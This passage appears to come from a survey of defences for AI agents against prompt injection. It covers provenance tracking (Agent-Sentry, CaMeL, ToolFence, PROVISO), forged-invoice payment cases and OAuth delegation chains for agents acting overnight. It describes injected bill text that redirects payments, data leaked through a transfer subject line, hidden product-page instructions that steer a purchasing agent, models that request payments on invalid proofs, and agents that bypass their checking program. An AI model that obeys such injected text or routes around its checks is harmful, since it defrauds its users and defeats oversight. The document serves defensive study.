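1. **A classifier examines the graph.** It uses 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the number of retrievals before the call, to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. It allows the call below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards. An alternative version replaces the learned classifier with combinations of eleven hand-written detectors.
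2. **An allowlist covers known values.** It contains recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. A value on the list must also come from a trusted source this time.
3. **A language model judges what remains.** It receives the user's prompt, the proposed call, the labels and a short excerpt of the untrusted text. It allows values that come from ordinary content, such as the account field of a bill, and blocks values from passages that give the agent orders.

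One test case shows why the source of a value matters as well as the value itself. Some users ask the agent to email a colleague named Lily, and some attackers try to make it email the same address. An ordinary allowlist can't permit the legitimate emails without also permitting the attack. In the attack, Agent-Sentry traces the address to a tool's output and consults the judge, which blocks the call because the user didn't ask to email anyone.

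The judge looks for instructions because most injected text contains them. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that it won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place.

On Agent-Sentry's own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, the version with the learned classifier allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of successful attacks. It needed the judge for only 3.1% of decisions. On AgentDojo (the simulated workplace) and AgentDyn (a benchmark with more open-ended tasks), Agent-Sentry reports allowing 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocking 94.3% of attacks, but this version was fitted to the same runs it was tested on. The paper argues that this is fair because the rival systems' policies also draw on full knowledge of the benchmark.

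Results on held-out runs are a better guide to how the system would perform in a new deployment. The version with hand-written detectors allowed 87.1% of legitimate held-out runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks, while the learned version allowed 69.1% and blocked 91.2%. The learned version was trained on few legitimate examples. User requests in AgentDojo also tend to resemble "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", where the account number comes from an untrusted file, so legitimate payments look like attacks.

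### Who labels and who decides in CaMeL, ToolFence and PROVISO

CaMeL tracks where data comes from to stop false data as well as injected instructions, and it doesn't let the models label the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks those tags against policies written as Python functions. Text in an email can change the value that the second model extracts, but it can't rewrite the plan or remove the tag.

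Even these labels can miss dependencies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that if a plan fails, CaMeL retries outside the part of the system that checks policies. The new attempt depends on error messages from the previous one but starts with clean labels. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the risk, but this gives no formal guarantee.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, let the agent work in its usual loop and put a controller between it and the tools. Before the agent reads anything else, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and a rule for each argument:

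- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a named tool.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because it isn't sensitive.

A program without a language model checks each call against these permissions. If the user asked for one payment of $100 to BillPay, the program rejects a payment of $100 to anyone else and a second payment to BillPay. When the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, another model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it, and tool output alone can never add one.

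*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written rules with a small neural network. An adapter for each deployment labels text as trusted or external. The network then compares the agent's proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing or doing the task another way, and picks the one with the higher expected value. It learns these values from the outcomes of past cases. Yan and colleagues include the alternative because blocking an action also has downsides, such as leaving an invoice unpaid.

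| System | Source of the labels | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | The agent's model, with checks against the text | A classifier, an allowlist and a language model |
| CaMeL | The interpreter that runs the plan | Policies written in code |
| ToolFence | A controller outside the agent | Fixed checks of permissions that a separate model drew up; another model reviews additions |
| PROVISO | An adapter written for each deployment | A neural network trained on outcomes |

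### Attack success and task completion

The table gives results on AgentDojo, and Sequeira and Iqbal's figures also include AgentDyn. The three teams used different models and measures, so comparisons are safest within one team's results.

| Tested by | Defence | Attacks that got through | Legitimate tasks completed or allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| Li and colleagues | CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% |
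| Li and colleagues | ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% |
| Yan and colleagues | PROVISO | 0.28% | 87.6% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | CaMeL | 0.7% | 31.0% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | Agent-Sentry, hand-written detectors | 6.8% | 87.1% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | Agent-Sentry, learned classifier | 8.8% | 69.1% |

Agent-Sentry's figures need the most care. It judged recordings of attacks that had already succeeded, so the 6.8% it missed is a share of successful attacks, not of all attempts. If a fifth of attempts succeed against an undefended agent, missing 6.8% of those would let through about 1.4% of all attempts. The recorded legitimate runs had also already succeeded, whereas CaMeL had to complete its tasks live with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL's 31.0% therefore probably includes some failures unrelated to security.

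Even so, CaMeL's protection seems to make agents slower and less able to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance, but later tests found a larger loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies turned on. With them off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. Another system in that test, Randori, completed about as many tasks with policies as CaMeL did without them and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL took almost 13 times as long to run as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long.

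ToolFence gives the best direct evidence that tracing individual arguments matters. On another benchmark with Llama 3.3, removing the rules for sensitive arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0% and barely changed task completion. ToolFence did less well against attacks that spread their instructions over many emails, calendar entries and files. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the success rate of these attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%. That was the lowest rate in the comparison, but it is still high for an agent that can move money.

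PROVISO may be a good way to choose between actions, but its tests don't show that it succeeds by tracking where text came from. On AgentDojo, the network chose between complete runs by two agents that already had their own defences. Each defence let through about 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks when tested alone, so choosing between the runs mainly improved task completion. External text also entered as part of each run, without a separate label. On another benchmark, for detecting malicious add-ons, Yan and colleagues removed the role labels altogether, and the score fell only from 85.8 to 85.3. The tests also didn't include attacks designed to defeat PROVISO.

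### Paying the invoice in an email

The Harlow invoice is difficult for all of these systems because the user says only which invoice to pay and wants the agent to take the account number from untrusted text. Yan and colleagues' main example is easier because the user names the correct account in the request, so a different number in the invoice is clearly wrong.

A strict rule could require the recipient to appear in the user's request or in the account's payment history. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a rule of this kind. In one AgentDojo attack, a user named Emma Johnson asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains a message signed with her name that requests a transfer to another account. The agent follows the message, but the rule blocks the transfer because Emma never named the account and has never paid it. In another attack, the agent tries to leak private data in the subject line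 of a $0 transfer. The rule blocks this too because the recipient is unknown, without checking the subject line.

If the company has never paid Harlow before, the same rule will block Harlow's genuine invoice. A looser rule could accept a number from any source the user told the agent to use, which here is the invoice. The agent could then pay Harlow, and the rule would still reject a number from some other email. But it would also accept a forged number in the invoice itself.

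| Account number | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, for a supplier the company has paid before | Pay | Pay |
| Genuine, for a new supplier | Block (improper block) | Pay |
| Forged, in a separate email that tells the agent to use it | Block | Block |
| Forged, in the new supplier's invoice | Block | Pay (improper permit) |

The new supplier's genuine invoice and the forged one produce the same provenance graph. In both cases, the user asked for the payment, the number came from the email the user named, and the company has never used that number before. A rule based only on these facts must allow both payments or block both. Agent-Sentry's judge also reads the wording, but a careful forger can leave the wording unchanged.

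To separate the two, the program needs evidence that the forger doesn't control. Several kinds are available, and they help in different cases:

- **Authentication of the email.** A DMARC pass for Harlow's domain rules out a stranger who merely typed Harlow's address. It doesn't rule out someone who has broken into Harlow's mailbox, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites accountancy guidance that describes invoice fraud as a combination of compromised supplier correspondence and altered payment details.
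- **Other records.** In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent received an email requesting a configuration change, compared its values with five local files that agreed with one another, and refused. It also refused after the attacker planted a false file, because the other files still disagreed. For an established supplier, old invoices could play this part. A new supplier has none.
- **The user's confirmation.** The banking assistant in *GreyZone* (2026), a test in which a note on an invoice tries to redirect the payment, asks the user to confirm before it pays. This works if the user knows the right payee or account number. A user who checks the number against the forged invoice will find that it matches.
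- **A call to the supplier.** Someone can ring Harlow on a number taken from the signed contract, not from the invoice, and ask for the account details. This is an active challenge, like sending a code to an owner's known account. It is slow, but the company can store the answer, and the strict rule will then pass Harlow's later invoices.

A company could therefore use the strict rule and ask for more evidence when it blocks a payment. How well this works depends on how many legitimate payments the rule blocks.

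### When improper blocks outnumber the attacks caught

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 payments a month, 10 of which have forged details. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of the forgeries and blocks 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Payments | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 9,990 | about 100 |

The check is right about 99% of honest payments, yet about 11 of every 12 blocks are mistakes. In general, if *a* is the share of payments that are forged, *d* the share of forgeries that the check catches, and *f* the share of honest payments that it blocks, then

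improper blocks per attack caught = *f*(1 − *a*) / (*d* × *a*)

In this example, the check blocks about 11 honest payments for every attack it catches. If only one payment in 10,000 were forged, it would block about 111 for every attack caught. At the example's original forgery rate, the check could block at most about one honest payment in 1,100 without blocking more honest payments than attacks.

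This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. About 39% of the runs in Sequeira and Iqbal's benchmark were attacks. At their average rates, the learned version would catch roughly 17 attacks for every improper block on that benchmark, but at the invented company it would make about 37 improper blocks for every attack it caught.

A check whose blocks are usually wrong can still be worthwhile. In the example, it is worthwhile if a forged payment does more than about 11 times as much harm as an improper block. That seems likely if a block takes up five minutes of someone's time and a forgery loses thousands of dollars. But the reviewer has to stay alert through about 11 honest payments for each forged one, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all of their prompts.

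The same check may not be worthwhile if the agent is only adding calendar entries, because a wrong entry may do little more harm than a wrongly blocked one.

### Intent-to-execution integrity

Even perfect labels would establish only where a value came from. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a stronger goal: what an agent does should faithfully reflect what its user intended. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, and a correct agent should preserve the meaning of the request. Their goal combines four properties:

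- **Instruction integrity:** Every action must trace back to an instruction from the authenticated user. The user may delegate, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe.
- **Data flow integrity:** Data may go only where its origin permits. A password from a settings file must not end up in an outgoing email.
- **Judgment integrity:** Irrelevant text must not sway the agent's decisions.
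- **Tool integrity:** A tool must do only what its description declares.

Tracing calls and arguments to their sources addresses the first two. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing both and providing neither of the others. (That rating takes the design as specified, while *The LLMbda Calculus* found the gap in its retries.)

A tool call can violate the other two even when its origin is correct. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best kettle under $50, and a seller has filled a product page with invented expert praise. The agent buys that kettle. The call traces back to the user's request, but the praise distorted the agent's choice. A malicious tool causes a different failure. An image generator might produce the picture the user wanted while secretly copying the user's login keys. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the marketplace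 for OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in Agents of Chaos.

They define judgment integrity with an equation. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let *δ* be added text that wouldn't change the correct answer, and *d* ⊕ *δ* the material with that text included. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such *δ*,

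*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

No existing method guarantees this, because an agent comparing kettles has to read what sellers wrote about them. Qu and colleagues accept that their goal is out of reach for now and offer it as a standard for measuring defences, much as formal verification is a standard for programs too large to verify.

They also argue that the four properties together are sufficient, because at each step an agent reasons, constructs a tool call or runs a tool, and the properties cover every way an attacker could corrupt those operations. The forged Harlow invoice casts doubt on this. The user told the agent to pay the invoice, the account number came from the source the user chose, and the bank's tool works as described. Judgment integrity doesn't clearly help either, because it covers only text that is irrelevant to the answer, and the account number is the answer.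 The agent could satisfy all four properties, at least as they are worded, and still pay the forger, because none of them requires evidence that the invoice is true.

A false value can even come from the user. In one evaluation of ToolFence, the monitor wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a single task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord, so the label "user" was correct. Li and colleagues conclude that checking a value's origin can't distinguish a number the user legitimately supplied from one that an attacker tricked the user into supplying.

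An agent can also miss the user's intent without an attack. If a user writes "pay the bill" and the inbox contains three genuine bills, the agent may pay the wrong one even though the account number is correctly labelled. Sequeira and Iqbal leave such requests outside the scope of their defence. The agent would have to ask the user which bill to pay.

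## Agents acting for other agents: delegation records and signatures

The systems in the previous case each monitored one agent working directly for its user. Agents can also pass work to other agents, which may belong to other companies and may finish the job hours later. Delegation means that one party gives another limited authority to act for it. After two or three delegations, a tool can receive a request from a sender its operator has never dealt with, even though the user did ask for the work.

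### An order at two in the morning

Nadia runs a café that has an account with a coffee wholesaler. On Monday afternoon she asks her agent, A, to buy 20 kilograms of beans at a good price:

1. At 4 p.m., A hires agent B, which a purchasing company runs on its own servers.
2. At 6 p.m., B schedules a job for 2 a.m., when the wholesaler publishes new prices.
3. At 2 a.m., the job calls the wholesaler's ordering tool and orders the beans on the café's account.

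The wholesaler's channel record for Nadia contains only her web login. The strict and feasible rules from the Agents of Chaos case would both improperly block the order because it comes from B's server. The loose rule would accept it because Nadia is on record, but it would also accept the same order from anyone who used her name.

Adding B's server to the record wouldn't help much. A chose B without asking Nadia and may choose another agent next time, and B's server also places orders for other cafés. The wholesaler can't confirm the order with Nadia, who is asleep, or with A, whose session ended when it handed over the task. It therefore needs evidence sent with the request, like the signature sent with an email.

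### Subject and actor in an OAuth token

Most proposals for such evidence build on OAuth, which lets people give an application access to, say, their calendar without handing over a password (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). An authorization server obtains the user's consent and issues an access token, which the application presents with its requests. Many access tokens are signed lists of statements called claims.

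The "sub" claim, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the token carries. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows instructions on a web page and uses an employee's token to export a customer list in the middle of the night. The logs record an ordinary export by the employee.

RFC 8693, an IETF standard from January 2020, adds an "act" claim for the actor. It also defines token exchange, in which a program sends the authorization server one token and receives another for a different purpose or holder. After three such exchanges, the night job's token could contain this:

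`{"sub": "nadia", "act": {"sub": "night-job", "act": {"sub": "agent-b", "act": {"sub": "agent-a"}}}}`

The outermost actor makes the request, and the earlier actors are nested inside it. Commercial software has started to offer this, and FusionAuth, which makes login software, added token exchange for agents acting for users in version 1.70.

The wholesaler can now see that the job acts for Nadia, but *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps. The act claim identifies the agents but doesn't record what each one was allowed to do. The authorization server alone writes the claim, so there is no proof that A agreed to delegate to B. Token exchange also has no step at which the server can ask the user whether one agent may delegate to another.

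### A chain of narrowing permissions

Liu and colleagues propose a second claim, delegation_chain, which holds a signed record of each time one agent passes authority to another. Their draft of 6 June 2026 is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. It expires on 8 December unless a new version replaces it.

For Nadia's order, the chain might look like this, with the newest record first:

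| Record | From | To | Permission | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | Night job | One order of 20 kg of coffee, up to $300 | Monday, 6 p.m. |
| 1 | A | B | Coffee orders, up to $400 | Monday, 4 p.m. |
| None, only a reference | Nadia | A | Any orders on the café's account, up to $600 | Monday, 3:55 p.m. |

The records in the chain contain an identifier that an auditor can later use to look up Nadia's own consent, which isn't itself one of those records.

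The authorization server signs every delegation record. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that the agent passing on the authority sign it too. Both signatures cover the same fields, including the permission, so a corrupt server can't invent a delegation or raise a limit without the agent's key. If a deployment omits the agents' signatures, the wholesaler has to trust the server.

When the order arrives, the wholesaler can check the chain without contacting anyone:

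1. It verifies the signatures.
2. It checks that the current actor in the act claim is the recipient in record 0.
3. It checks that the records join up (B received its authority in record 1 before passing some of it on in record 0) and that their times are in order.
4. It checks that no permission is wider than the one it came from. If record 0 allowed $500, the chain would fail because A gave B only $400.
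5. It compares the order with the permission in record 0.

The draft also lets an authorization server pause a delegation and send the user a page to approve it, for example when an agent hires another for the first time or when authority passes to another organisation. A's hiring of B meets both conditions, so Nadia could approve it at 4 p.m., while she is awake.

In practice, a chain may contain much less than this one. The permission fields are optional, and Liu and colleagues expect deployments to typically use only OAuth scopes, which are short labels such as "cart:read". A scope can separate reading from ordering, but it is too general to express a $300 limit on one coffee order.

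### When a scheduled job loses its user

Once the wholesaler accepts the order, its own programs for stock, billing and delivery also need information about who is behind it. Transaction tokens are short-lived signed tokens that carry this information from program to program within one organisation. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), another individual draft, proposes an extension for agents. It is dated 22 May 2026, with a stated expiry date of 23 November.

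Under Raut's rules, the sub and act claims stay fixed for the whole transaction, and the scope can only narrow. A separate field records the agent that started the chain, the agent now acting and the number of steps so far. Raut uses act for the agent that obtained the original access token, while Liu and colleagues use it for the agent making the current request. A program that accepts both kinds of token would have to check which rule applies, or it might attribute the request to the wrong agent.

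Raut distinguishes work that a person starts from work that an agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event. In the first case, `sub` is the person and `act` can identify the agent. In the second, the agent logs in with its own credentials, `sub` is normally the agent, and there is no `act` claim.

B's night job starts on a schedule. If B's programmers have the job log in with its own credentials, the token will identify the job but not Nadia. The wholesaler will refuse a legitimate order or, worse, charge it to the café because B is a familiar customer. To avoid this, B has to store the authority it received from A and have the job present it at 2 a.m. The charter of the IETF's WIMSE working group, in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, also lists long-lived and asynchronous transactions among the difficult cases for passing on a user's identity.

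### Identifying an agent at another company

The IETF's WIMSE working group deals with identity for software that runs across several systems. Its main text on agents began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. The group has adopted that draft, and by 9 September 2026 its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims (short for Agent Identity Management System), had replaced the July version. Adoption means the group has taken on the work, but it does not make the draft an approved IETF standard.

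The July version treats an agent as a workload, a running piece of software. Each agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys, which many programs use today as passwords, because they tend to last a long time and anyone who copies one can use it.

An agent can prove its identity when it opens a connection or in each request it sends. The first method resembles a reverse-path check because the receiver relies on how the request arrived. It fails when a proxy ends one connection and opens another, because the receiver then sees only the proxy. A signature on the request remains valid through the proxy, for the same reason that Ana's email signature remained valid through a forwarding address.

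The wholesaler also needs a reason to accept an identity that another company issued. Under Carleton's (2026) proposal, *Workload Authorization Grant*, the wholesaler would decide once whether to trust a platform that hosts agents, then accept the platform's signed statements about each agent. A later version of the draft, with co-authors from OpenAI and elsewhere, excludes access on behalf of a user. The wholesaler would therefore learn that the job belongs to B's company, but not that the job acts for Nadia.

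Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, concludes that no widely deployed mechanism yet covers the whole case. This individual draft from August 2026 describes the problem and lists ten requirements without choosing a solution. Three of them matter most for the night job:

- The wholesaler must be able to check the chain without a special agreement with A's company, since agents from thousands of companies may place orders.
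- It must be able to decide without calling A's company at the time of the order. A call takes time, fails if the other company's server is down, and lets that company see every use of the authority.
- It must be able to confirm that no agent along the way has replaced Nadia with somebody else. Reece notes that token exchange gives an outside party no such guarantee.

Reece accepts that the first requirement has a limit. The wholesaler can download the public keys of A's company automatically, but it still has to establish that they really belong to that company. No protocol removes this initial act of trust, though it only has to happen once, because the company can sign each new key with the old one.

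The IETF is still at an early stage in its work on agent delegation. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on tracing delegation by agents, in addition to the discussions in the OAuth and WIMSE groups.

### Models that act on invalid proofs

Signatures help only if a program checks them. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (October 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues measured what happens when a language model decides whether to act and a separate program decides whether to allow the action.

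In a typical task, an agent reads that someone has approved an expense claim. The true status is hidden from it. The agent can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. If it requests the payment, a program at the payment tool checks the proof of approval. Let *S*(*π*) be the set of people or systems whose genuine signatures appear in proof *π*, and let *Q* be any group whose joint approval is enough. The program accepts the proof if

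- the signatures apply to this exact action and claim,
- the proof is recent enough, and
- some qualified group *Q* is contained in *S*(*π*).

One experiment, with 48 tasks, included invalid proofs for claims that were false:

| Model | Requested the action | Action went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

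The zeros in the last column are expected because the program follows fixed rules and every payment had to pass through it. The main finding is in the middle column, which shows that two of the four models would have made more than half of the payments if the decision had been theirs. The models couldn't have verified the signatures, because a model receives only a written description of a proof. It can notice an old date but not a signature that fails to match its key.

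Proof of authority can make a model less careful. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 was 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to request an action based on a false claim when the message came with authenticated, delegated authority. Its requests based on true claims rose by a similar amount. The model had no way to tell true claims from false ones in this test, so the credentials made it more likely to request action without improving its accuracy.

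The checking program can't detect a false claim with a valid proof either. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers whose approval is enough:

*κ* = min |*Q*|

The number of signers an attacker must control, *κ*, is 1 if any single signer can approve a payment and 2 if the rule requires two out of three. In a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an attacker who controlled fewer than *κ* signers never got a false claim paid, and an attacker who controlled *κ* signers succeeded every time. This confirms how the rule works but is weak evidence of how often models would fail, because the tasks were artificial and the team picked Llama partly for its behaviour in a pilot.

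Requiring more signatures makes an attack harder but may also stop legitimate work. Under the two-out-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

### A misled agent with a valid chain

An attacker can also get a valid chain without stealing a key. Suppose the wholesaler's catalogue includes beans from outside sellers, and one seller hides a line in its product page telling purchasing agents that cafés should always choose its beans. B reads the page and accepts the claim. At 2 a.m. the job orders 20 kilograms of stale beans for $299. Every check passes, because Nadia authorised A, A delegated to B, B created the job, and the price is within the limit.

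B is a confused deputy, a program with genuine authority that someone else has tricked into misusing it. Reece uses the term for a case where a chain can help, when the agent applies its authority to the wrong person's property. If the hidden text had made B charge the beans to another café, the wholesaler could have refused, because the chain identifies Nadia and she has no right to use that café's account. Reece therefore requires separate tests of the agent's authority and the user's own rights. The purchase of stale beans passes both tests, and Reece says that misuse of legitimate authority after a prompt injection is out of scope.

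An order that B placed after a fair comparison of prices would carry the same chain as the order for stale beans, so the wholesaler can't tell them apart. Similarly, a network provider can't detect forgery within a customer cone when both senders share a link. A filter nearer the forger solves the network's problem, but it wouldn't help here because B sends both orders and identifies itself correctly in each. Only software inside B could detect the difference, for instance by tracing the choice of product back to the seller's page, and the wholesaler can't verify that B runs such software.

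The narrowing permissions limit the loss to one order of at most $300. If B had used Nadia's login, it could have spent as much as the account allowed.

The wholesaler could require A to sign the final order as well, which would help if A checked the order independently. But if A reads the same product page or trusts B, it will sign. Zhu and colleagues' result for *κ* assumes that honest signers don't sign unsupported claims, but a misled agent signs them even though its key is secure. For this purpose, the wholesaler should count any agent that reads untrusted text as a signer that an attacker might control.

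Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving a language model access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text can't make the model reveal them. Bu (2026), writing on the WIMSE mailing list, recommends putting the credentials in a separate component with narrower rules than the planner. That component would block B from ordering a coffee machine, but B could still order the wrong coffee.

B must also have no other way to place orders. If its server has the café's password saved from an earlier purchase, a misled B can log in as Nadia and avoid the chain, much as the agents in Kodathala's trials bypassed their checking program.

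### Expiry and cancellation

Kasselman and colleagues prefer credentials that expire quickly, partly because a stolen one soon becomes useless without anyone having to cancel it. Overnight work makes this harder. If B delegates to the 2 a.m. job at 6 p.m., the job's token has to last eight hours. If B waits until 2 a.m. to delegate, its own token has to last that long, because Liu and colleagues require the delegator's token to be valid at the time of delegation. B could use a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, but the refresh token would then have to stay valid overnight.

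B can reduce the risk by asking for a token that works only between 2:00 and 2:15. Reece also requires the sender to prove that it holds a particular key, so someone who copies the token from a log can't use it.

Suppose Nadia finds beans elsewhere and cancels at 11 p.m. A's company adds the authority to a list of cancelled ones, but the wholesaler last downloaded that list at 10 p.m. What happens at 2 a.m. depends on how old a list the wholesaler is willing to use:

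| Maximum age of the list | At 2 a.m. | If A's company's server is down |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | The wholesaler uses its four-hour-old list and accepts the cancelled order | The same |
| 2 hours | The wholesaler downloads a new list and refuses the order | It refuses all orders that depend on the list, including legitimate ones |

Reece requires a limit of this kind and wants the receiver to refuse when its list is too old, but doesn't specify how long the limit should be. A wholesaler could reasonably allow several hours for coffee, which it can take back, but only minutes for a bank transfer.

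For actions with serious consequences, Reece also wants a person to approve the exact action, and the receiver may use that approval only once. Nadia can't give that approval at bedtime if the price isn't known until 2 a.m. The job would have to prepare the order and wait for her to wake up, and by then the price may have changed again. For ordinary purchases, a spending limit she sets in advance is more practical, though it still allows a bad order within the limit.

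### What a chain reveals

A chain that anyone can check also reveals information to everyone who receives it. The wholesaler learns which companies run Nadia's agents and how they divide the work. It also learns that A allowed B to spend up to $400, because it can't check that the $300 limit is lower without seeing the larger figure. A buyer would normally keep that larger figure from a seller.

The authorization server could leave out the earlier limits and certify only the last one. The wholesaler would learn less, but it would have to trust the server that nobody had exceeded their authority, which is one of the gaps the chain was supposed to close. The wholesaler could also avoid seeing the limits by checking each order with A's company, but A's company would then learn when and where Nadia shops.
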